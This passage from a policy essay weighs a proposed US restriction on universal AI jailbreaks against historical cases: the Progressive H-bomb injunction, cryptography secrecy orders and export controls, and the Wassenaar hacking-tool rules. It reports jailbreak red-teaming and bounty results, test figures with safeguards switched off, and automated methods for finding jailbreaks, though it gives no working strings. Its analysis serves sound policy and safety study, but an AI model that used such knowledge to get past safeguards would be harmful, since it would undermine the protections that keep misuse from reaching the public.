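**Public facts can become secret when somebody combines them.** The government accepted that some of Morland's material was public, but it claimed the power to classify the result if the facts became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated." Warren found this persuasive. He thought it took skill to recognize which facts mattered, and gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few other people could have done.

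The defence cited an Espionage Act case in which Judge Learned Hand ruled that condensing and rearranging public information gave a foreign country no forbidden advantage. Goodale objected that all invention combines facts in the public domain, so the government's theory would let it claim any new idea about atomic energy.

Kidder and Bethe came closest to the real disagreement in letters they exchanged during the case. Kidder argued that a foreign team searching systematically would certainly find the relevant articles and would deduce the secret once it put them side by side. Bethe replied that they differed over whether to consider the articles "independently, or collected together". If a government that wants the bomb will collect the articles anyway, publishing the combination saves it only a little time. Warren thought it might save a lot, and pointed out that only five countries had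 hydrogen bombs about 26 years after the first American test. But that is weak evidence that the idea was hard to find, because a country also needs advanced industry and a reason to build a hydrogen bomb.

This argument would be easier to test with a jailbreak. Suppose someone combines several published tricks into a string that works, although none of them works alone. A tester could try each trick separately and show that the combination adds something, but the test could not show how soon an attacker would have tried the same combination.

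The government argued that publication would cause grave and irreparable harm because the article offered a shortcut to countries that would otherwise face years of costly experiments. The defence answered that this harm was neither certain nor immediate, since another government would first have to decide to build the weapon, then spend billions of dollars and carry out tests. Judge Warren agreed that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends.

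Warren concluded that the damage would be direct and immediate, which is hard to reconcile with this account of how it would happen. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart had asked whether disclosure would "surely" cause such damage, but Warren's conclusions of law refer to a "likelihood" of it. The *New York Times* and other newspapers pointed out the change when they supported the magazine's appeal.

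### Weighing a mistake in either direction

Warren admitted that he might be wrong, and based his decision partly on the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court could correct only the first mistake. He called this the "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, so he thought the injunction would do the public little harm. The defence replied that courts should not decide what the press needs to print.

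Irreversible harm does deserve extra weight, but Warren compared a sure loss of free speech with the worst conceivable result of publication. Let *p* be the amount by which publication raises the chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm of that catastrophe and *C* the harm done by censorship. A restraint is then worthwhile only if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Warren discussed *H* and *C* but never estimated *p*. If *H* is human extinction, almost any *p* above zero will justify censorship, even of articles that add very little to what is already in the library.

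People could make the same argument about a jailbreak that might help someone start a pandemic. They would need to show how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, and whether the developer could block it before anyone used it. If the developer could, publishing the jailbreak by mistake would be easier to correct than publishing a bomb design.

### What the case settled

The case settled very little law. Warren had decided only that the government would probably win and that the magazine should wait to publish until the case was resolved. He heard no live testimony, and the defence never cross-examined the government's experts. The appeals court lifted his order without ruling on whether Congress may restrict information produced by private citizens from the moment it exists. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the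 disclosures, so no criminal trial tested the question either.

The magazine had wanted a ruling. Its lawyers told the appeals court that if the government could end a case whenever it chose, it might never have to defend the Act. DeVolpi and colleagues think the Hansen letter gave officials a way to drop the case without damaging their interpretation of the law. The timing fits that view, since the government withdrew four days after the appeal hearing, before the judges had decided. But the letter's publication also gave the government a genuine reason to stop.

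MTSU describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for decisions about classified information. Other judges can cite it, but a trial court's opinion does not bind them. It also gives less support to restricting information from the moment it exists than the result suggests. Warren relied on a finding that publication would cause irreparable harm, not on the article's subject alone, and added that this harm would have justified an injunction even without the Act. A statute that banned every universal jailbreak string without proof of harm would go further than he did.

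### Whether an official objection would confirm a jailbreak

Morland had no way to test his account of the bomb. The Argonne physicists thought the general layout reasonable but could not tell how closely it matched a real warhead. Government lawyers acknowledged, in a memorandum they first filed in secret, that suing had confirmed the restricted information as "in fact essentially correct". Cabinet secretaries and the directors of weapons laboratories had already vouched for it in public affidavits. DeVolpi and colleagues believe that without this confirmation the material had almost no value to another country.

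Even the deletions gave clues. The censors removed the page numbers from the references to textbooks and articles in Postol's second affidavit, but left them in an identical list attached to his first. A reader could compare the two lists and see which pages mattered.

An official objection would tell the holder of a jailbreak string much less. Anyone with access to the model can test the string, so the government would reveal little by confirming that it works. The objection would reveal more if few people had access to the model, or if the holder had only a description of the technique. It could also help people who had neither the string nor a description, by showing them which of the many jailbreaks that people boast about online was worth looking for.

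An attacker who tries the string can see that the model has answered a question about a pathogen but may not know enough biology to tell whether the answer is right. If government scientists stated in court that the jailbreak produced accurate and dangerous instructions, they would be vouching for the answers, much as Bethe and Rosengren vouched for Morland's article. To reduce this danger, officials could file the evidence in secret or say only that the string met the statutory definition. But if a court wanted proof of harm, as Warren did, officials would have to discuss the answers somewhere.

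Jailbreaks are easy to check, which also supports one part of the case for secrecy. A country that read Morland's article still needed factories, materials and years of work, whereas a person who copies a working jailbreak string can use it at once, even if carrying out the model's instructions takes much longer. A court order issued after the string had spread would therefore achieve very little.

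### Whether a lawsuit would reveal more than the jailbreak

When it printed the article, The Progressive commented that the attempt to suppress it had disclosed "far more technical information" than the article contained. The magazine had an interest in believing this, but the history of the case supports it. Rosengren and a colleague, William Grayson, said in an affidavit that the government's secret filings covered the same concepts as the defence's, added important design information and corrected significant errors. Many of those filings became public after the case ended. The defence's search for evidence also drew attention to the report at Los Alamos, and the dispute was one of Hansen's reasons for writing to Senator Percy.

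A lawsuit over a jailbreak could have similar effects. To prove that a string was universal, the government would have to give the court a set of dangerous questions and the model's answers to them. The defence would look for earlier publications and might test the string on other models. Those records could be more useful to an attacker than the string, especially if they showed where the safeguards were weakest. A judge could order them kept secret, but they would stay secret only if the lawyers and experts on both sides handled them more carefully than the government handled its weapons reports.

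Publicity would probably start a larger search, too. Rotow had to find the right shelf in Los Alamos, whereas anyone with an account could start trying to reproduce a reported jailbreak that evening. But the developer could repair the model during the case. After six months, the length of the restraint on *The Progressive*, the jailbreak might no longer work on that model. The government would then have less reason to continue, and the case could end, as that one did, before any higher court had ruled on restriction at birth.

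## Cryptography: secrecy orders, voluntary review and export licences

In October 1978, five months before the government sued *The Progressive*, the journal *Science* published the first press interview by a director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, was worried that university researchers had begun to publish on cryptography, the science of secret writing, which had long belonged almost entirely to governments. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes the journal's report that Inman wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Act, under which officials could classify any American's work.

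Congress never gave it to him. Officials relied instead on secrecy orders for patent applications, a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers, and export licences. Each restricted some private cryptography work, but none made that work secret from the moment it existed.

The comparison with jailbreaks has a large flaw. Cryptography covers both making and breaking codes, and the government mainly feared that good codes would spread and hide foreign messages from the NSA. A universal jailbreak defeats a protection, so it is more like breaking a code. Most of the people who fought the government in court wanted to publish protective software.

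### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies inspect patent applications. If the head of an agency believes that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order. The inventor cannot obtain a patent or tell others about the invention without permission, and can go to prison for up to two years for disobeying. An order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it.

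The law applies to private inventors who have never worked for the government or seen a classified document, which gives supporters of a jailbreak statute a real precedent. However, an official has to read the application before the invention becomes secret, and the inventor receives a written order. Under a restriction at birth, a universal jailbreak would be restricted as soon as someone found it, without an official's review or a written order to the finder.

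Secrecy orders are easier to impose than to end. The House committee counted 3,435 in force in mid-1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) reports 5,520 in force in September 2014, after a year in which agencies imposed 97 orders and lifted 22. In one case the Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until 1975. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but had made only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the department's patent board had requested.

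George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one of these orders in 1978. The university had applied for a patent on his encryption device the previous October, through an affiliated foundation, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Six months later the Patent Office notified him of the order by letter. The university objected publicly, and in June a university official testified about the case to a Senate subcommittee. By then the government had lifted the order, as Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978) reported.

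Inman called the order a "bureaucratic error", because Davida's material had already appeared in print. Middle managers at the NSA had requested the order, and the agency had no internal procedure for challenging them. Inman set up a senior committee to review such requests, and it found the order unwarranted.

When members of the new committee disagreed about a device that Carl Nicolai's group had invented to scramble radio conversations, Inman authorized a secrecy order himself. He said that where there was uncertainty, "we should err on the side of national security". Judge Warren reasoned similarly a few months later in the *Progressive* case.

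Inman also said that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had sent his work to a journal instead of the Patent Office. He took a patent application as a sign that the inventor wanted to share the idea only for profit. The House committee disagreed and cited the tyre company Goodyear, which had applied for patents on a method of destroying toxic waste and promised to give them to the public. But Inman was right about how the law works, because it restricts only people who apply for a patent. Someone who finds a jailbreak string has no reason to apply for one.

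### Voluntary review of research papers

The government had less control over research papers. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that researchers who discussed cryptography might break the export laws. The society still held a symposium that autumn, but faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support if the government objected. The government took no action. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

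Inman made his case to the public in January 1979, in a speech he called unprecedented. He thought the spread of cryptographic knowledge could damage intelligence work. The developments he listed included books and articles describing "sophisticated attacks on commercially available cryptographic equipment", the closest equivalent in his speech to a published jailbreak. He did not want to stop all private research, and he acknowledged that companies and individuals needed good encryption because American communications were vulnerable to foreign powers and criminals.

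In March 1980 Inman told the House subcommittee that his agency and the academics were now looking for a form of regulation, not necessarily a new law, that might suit both sides. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought researchers and an NSA lawyer together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. The group's February 1981 report proposed that authors send the NSA their cryptography papers before publishing them. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any objection. An advisory committee that included outsiders could consider disagreements, but authors and publishers would be free to ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary and would harm research.

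Some researchers had other reasons to distrust the NSA. In August 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, learned that the National Science Foundation would not pay for parts of his proposed research because the NSA wanted to fund them. He did not know what would happen if he took the NSA's money and it then tried to classify his results. "It's a very frightening collusion between agencies," he told *Science*. His colleague Ronald Rivest worried that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography to cover basic computer science.

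Authors submitted papers under the voluntary scheme, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. A dispute in 1989 showed that the scheme could do little when somebody refused to cooperate. Xerox had sent the agency a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a reviewer had given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed controls on cryptography, and he posted it on an internet newsgroup.

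The practice faded without a formal end. It had placed little burden on researchers, and it let the NSA raise concerns it could not explain in public. It may have kept some harmful details out of print, though there is no public evidence of how many. Its weakness was that the people most willing to submit papers were also those most likely to respect a private request. The standing process CNAS proposes for jailbreak reports would have the same weakness unless Congress made reporting compulsory.

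### Encryption as a munition

The government's strongest tool was export control. The State Department's Munitions List put encryption software under the same rules as tanks and radar, so anyone sending it abroad needed a licence. Because foreigners could download files from American computers, officials treated posting software on the internet as exporting it.

Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated whether he had broken export rules from 1993 until January 1996, then dropped the matter without charging him or explaining why. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code, its human-readable text, as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan into a computer.

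Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged this distinction between paper and disk. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. Officials said he did not, but when he asked about a diskette holding the same source code, they ruled that it was a munition.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether the diskette belonged on the Munitions List. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the source code. But he found that the government was restricting what the diskette could do, not the ideas on it, and that the rule was narrow enough to pass the more lenient test courts apply to such restrictions.

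Karn had argued that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider whether this made the restriction pointless, calling that a foreign policy judgment for the president. He also thought the distinction between paper and disk was rational, because Karn admitted that using the printed code took more time and effort. That reasoning would hardly apply to a jailbreak string of a few lines, which a reader could retype in a minute.

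The ruling did not last. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding the constitutional questions, because the government had just moved most encryption controls to another department (*Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997). Two years later a new trial judge, Louis Oberdorfer, ordered a hearing on whether the diskette and the book differed for someone trying to produce a working program (*Karn v. United States Department of State*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The government changed its rules again before the court ruled on that question. Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot, and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes" he had got everything he wanted.

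#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explains that Snuffle was a method of encryption built around a one-way hash function, a calculation that turns an input into a short output from which nobody can easily recover the input. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show how easily a person could turn a hash function into encryption. The source code filled fewer than four pages and omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one. Mark and Scher's paper on governing AI research instead describes Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws in software. If that were right, the case would be a close precedent for publishing attacks.

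Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his academic paper, the source code and instructions in English. It told him he needed one for all three, and withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first held that source code was speech. She then held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. When the Commerce Department took over the rules, Bernstein challenged its version too, and won again in August 1997.

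In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Patel by two votes to one. The majority gave three reasons for striking down the rules:

- They applied directly to scientific expression, because cryptographers used source code to explain their ideas to each other.
- They let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the court thought was hardly a limit at all.
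- They lacked procedural safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software was speech. They expressly gave no opinion on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs, because Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher are therefore wrong to claim that the court ruled object code unprotected. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the judges did not have to decide whether such a danger would justify a licence.

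The government's main argument was that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority rejected this, adding that computers would soon obey spoken commands and that this should not give officials power over speech. That remark is clearly relevant to prompts. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, saying he thought that most people who exported encryption code wanted to use it rather than discuss it, and that Bernstein should have challenged how officials applied the rules to him instead of the rules as a whole.

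Bernstein's victory in the appeals court lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. According to Bernstein's timeline at cr.yp.to, the government first "added a big exception to the regulations", and the case went back to Patel. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules. Patel relied on this promise and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She told Bernstein that he could return to court if the government threatened to enforce them against him.

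#### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department decided that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. A district judge ruled against him, finding that encryption source code was too functional and not expressive enough to deserve First Amendment protection.

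In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared the code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. But the court did not strike down the export rules. The judges wrote that national security could outweigh free speech, but the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them. They left that question to the trial court, which also had to consider the newly relaxed regulations.

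It never got the chance, because Junger settled the case to avoid "risking our victory", as he explained in a comment carried by LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. His appeal is therefore the only one of the three that left a standing ruling on speech. That ruling covers whether source code is protected, but not how much.

### The rules after 1996

President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996. The software no longer counted as a munition, but most exporters still needed a licence. Commerce exempted most publicly available software from its controls, but not encryption software. The Ninth Circuit noted that Commerce let people export printed source code freely but reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

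In January 2000 the department removed most of these limits. People could post encryption source code for anyone to download if they told the government where to find it. Companies could sell ordinary retail products to most countries after a single technical review. Later rules removed published encryption source code from the export regulations. Since 2021, authors have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

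These changes brought encryption closer to the general rule that export regulations do not cover information its author has made public without restrictions on passing it on. Under that rule, officials can control a private transfer to a foreign company but not a published article. Restriction at birth would do the reverse for jailbreaks, because its main purpose is to stop people from publishing them. Congress or the Commerce Department could again make an exception, as Commerce did for encryption in 1996, but the Bernstein panel struck that exception down.

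### Why the government gave way

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog, suggests that the government eased its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The dates fit, since the transfer to Commerce came weeks before Patel's ruling of December 1996 and the relaxation of 2000 came before the larger Ninth Circuit panel could hear the case. The exception for published source code also gave Karn, Bernstein and Junger most of what they asked for.

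The government also freed retail products, which were not at issue in these cases, so fear of losing in court does not explain that decision. American software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and many members of Congress supported bills to end the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The government had dismissed the argument that encryption was already available abroad when Karn made it, but that argument became much harder to dismiss once companies could point to lost business.

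The need for better defences also helped loosen the export controls, because by the late 1990s people were sending credit card numbers over the internet and weak encryption exposed them to thieves. In 1996 a National Research Council committee that included former intelligence and defence officials had concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Commercial pressure probably did most to open the market for encryption products, while the lawsuits probably did most to lift restrictions on source code.

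Officials consistently warned that the spread of encryption would make surveillance harder. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told the court in Karn's case that as encryption products spread, the agency's foreign targets would find it easier to keep vital intelligence from the United States. The FBI warned that drug traffickers and terrorists would be able to plan crimes in private. Encryption did become common, and investigators have complained about it ever since. But officials never published an estimate of how much intelligence the controls had preserved, and Richey did not ask for one, so it is impossible to say how much the country lost by relaxing them.

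Some of the harm from keeping the controls is easier to see. To obtain export licences, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products, and many websites and browsers went on supporting it long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers use this weak encryption. The flaws, known as FREAK and Logjam, affected Americans as well as foreigners.

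### The attempt to control hacking tools

The closest earlier attempt to restrict knowledge of attacks began in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". The Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member controls under its own law. Intrusion software means programs that evade or defeat a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. Members wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

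The negotiators tried to spare security researchers. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Published information remained exempt. But a researcher who finds a flaw often has to tell the manufacturer exactly how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

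In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed an American version that would have required licences for many such exchanges. Security companies and researchers objected strongly. The proposal might have required a licence to describe an attack privately to a foreign manufacturer, but not to post the same attack online, where criminals could also read it. That autumn, because it could not be sure of complying with Japan's version of the rules, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest there that awards prizes for flaws, which the organizers then report to manufacturers.

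The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyberattack. The exemption covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a further exception for many other security exports.

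The exemption shows that a legislature can distinguish reporting a flaw from spreading it, at least in the text of a law. But the negotiators, who were experts and had meant to protect researchers from the start, still took four years to get the wording right. A statute on universal jailbreaks would need a similar exemption from the day it took effect. The Wassenaar controls also provide little evidence that restricting attack knowledge keeps it from attackers, because they exempt anything published and several countries with large hacking industries, including China and Israel, are not members.

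### Secrecy by choice in December 2026

AI companies have since produced cryptographic secrets of their own. On December 2, 2026, the US government urged organizations to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which mentioned no discovery. Three days later, two of the eight, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, revealed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

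Both companies had told the government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They also brought forward the replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent.

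The companies cited no legal order or statute as the reason for their silence. The Invention Secrecy Act would have applied only if they had sought a patent. The government may have pressed them in private, but their public account describes cooperation.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, publishing two attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use. A law that made cryptographic attacks secret from the moment they were found would have covered the July findings as well as the December ones, unless Congress had found a way to define the difference in advance.

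Conditions for voluntary secrecy were unusually good in December. Only two companies are known to have held the findings, both were already in contact with the government, and both used the vulnerable cryptography themselves. Delay also had a clear purpose, which was to give thousands of organizations time to replace their vulnerable systems. A developer, by contrast, can often block a jailbreak string without anyone else having to act, and the person who found it may be a stranger with no reason to keep it secret.

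The companies did not expect to stay silent indefinitely. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards to stop users from getting help with developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. A universal jailbreak that got past those safeguards could help an outsider find the same weaknesses, even if nobody at either company ever disclosed them.

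## How long a jailbreak can stay secret, and who gains when it is published

The case for restricting universal jailbreaks depends first on three factual claims: these jailbreaks unlock serious harm, publishing them adds to it, and a law could keep them from attackers. There is good evidence of what models can do without safeguards, but much less on how soon criminals would find a jailbreak that a researcher had kept secret, because criminals don't report how long they search. The nearest substitute comes from tests in which people attack a model with its developer's permission and record how long they took.

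### What a model can do once its safeguards are off

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest test of hacking ability (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Both models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show roughly what an attacker would get from a perfect jailbreak.

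The attacks were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks but not in Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure.

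Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. But an attacker who fails at one company can try another for another $168.

A jailbroken model also usually performs worse than one with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Because the two jailbreaks differed so much, the company expects attackers to find ones that reduce accuracy less.

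The evidence on biology is more mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory with either AI help or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do now.

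Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with more and fewer safeguards respectively, concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. A trial of novices cannot contradict that conclusion, because a trained biologist can act on advice that a novice could not use. However, publication would mostly spread a jailbreak to people without training, since a well-resourced group is more likely to be able to find its own.

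Reports of misuse show that criminals and terrorists want jailbreaks. Besides the Boko Haram training, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who have already used jailbreaks, and former Boko Haram members who said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. They don't say whether the jailbreaks in either report were universal or had been copied from a publication. The first premise therefore has strong support for cyberattacks with the newest models and weaker support for biology, while the second has very little direct evidence.

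### How long testers take to find one

AISI has jailbroken every model it has tried. In his December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one, using an attack that was already public, and over seven hours to jailbreak the later one. He credits the improvement to developers' spending on safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

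The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies by subject. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects that its developer had guarded less carefully. The latest models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours. Any estimate of how long a jailbreak would stay secret therefore has to specify the model and the subject.

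Anthropic published the most detailed figures in January 2026. It invited outsiders to attack four versions of its classifiers with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic also counted high-risk flaws, which had to work on more than five questions.

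| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal jailbreak |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 33 hours on average for a high-risk flaw |
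| Production | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours for the high-risk flaw |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, but this does not show that none exists. If every hour had the same chance of success, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with attackers succeeding as often as once every 580 hours on average. A hundred people each working six hours a week would put in that much time weekly, though most of them would probably be less skilled than Anthropic's testers.

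Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore does not prove that none exists, since a better-equipped team may still find one.

Automation has since made jailbreaks faster to find. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for attacking closed models, which CNAS says began a new era of easier discovery. That April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model performed as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too good at hacking to release widely.

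Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a later universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, but don't say how long it took to find. They also describe research at FAR.AI, which Gleave leads. Researchers there combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. If a model has a hundred working jailbreaks, hiding one protects very little, because an attacker needs only one of the other 99. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how fast attackers find any jailbreak as good as the hidden one.

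Developers' newest figures are better but uneven. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods, and the model has other safeguards besides refusal. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had. A new release can be easier to misuse in some respects than the one it replaces.

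### Whether AISI found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5

Two statements from June 2026 seem to conflict. The June 9 system card quotes AISI as saying its testers had jailbroken Fable 5's cyber safeguards within a few hours. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no tester, including AISI, had yet found a universal jailbreak.

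Both can be true, because the system card calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". AISI's first jailbreak got answers to single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the testers had extended it to longer tasks in which the model used software tools and sometimes carried out several malicious steps. The model did not reliably complete whole tasks, and AISI was still improving the attack when the model was released.

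CNAS's proposed severity scale helps clarify the disagreement by rating the range of requests a jailbreak works on separately from its depth, meaning whether it keeps working through a single question, a conversation or a long automated task. AISI's jailbreak had some range but little reliable depth. It might well have qualified as "universal" under CNAS's definition, which requires only that the same added text work on many different requests.

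AISI also cautioned that the hours it spent did not measure how strong the safeguards were. It had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long automated tasks. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. So even if the company's most favourable reading of the tests was right, a universal jailbreak might not stay hidden for long.

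### What happened with software flaws

Keeping a software flaw secret protects users only if attackers don't find it themselves, so security researchers have argued for two decades about how often flaws are rediscovered. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, suspected that programs contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one. If so, publishing a flaw tells attackers about something they would probably have missed. Ozment (2005) replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery* that about 8% of the flaws in a set of Microsoft security bulletins had more than one independent finder.

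Later studies used larger collections and got very different rates of rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that the holders had kept secret. An exploit lasted almost seven years on average, and outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at flaws that people had reported to software makers. Somebody else also reported 20% of those in the Android phone system within 90 days.

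Differences between the collections probably explain much of the gap. A spy agency or broker keeps the flaws it expects others to miss, whereas the Android finders were all searching a popular system at the same time, often for rewards. A universal jailbreak of a leading model seems closer to the Android case. Anyone with an account can look for one without source code, and by early June 2026 one public contest alone had drawn about 100,000 attempts on safeguards like Fable 5's.

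Both 2017 studies also predate AI systems that can search for flaws by themselves. Attackers can now automate much of the search for jailbreaks too, as AISI does, so the studies' rates are more useful as a lower limit than as a forecast.

### Why a jailbreak ages faster than a bomb design

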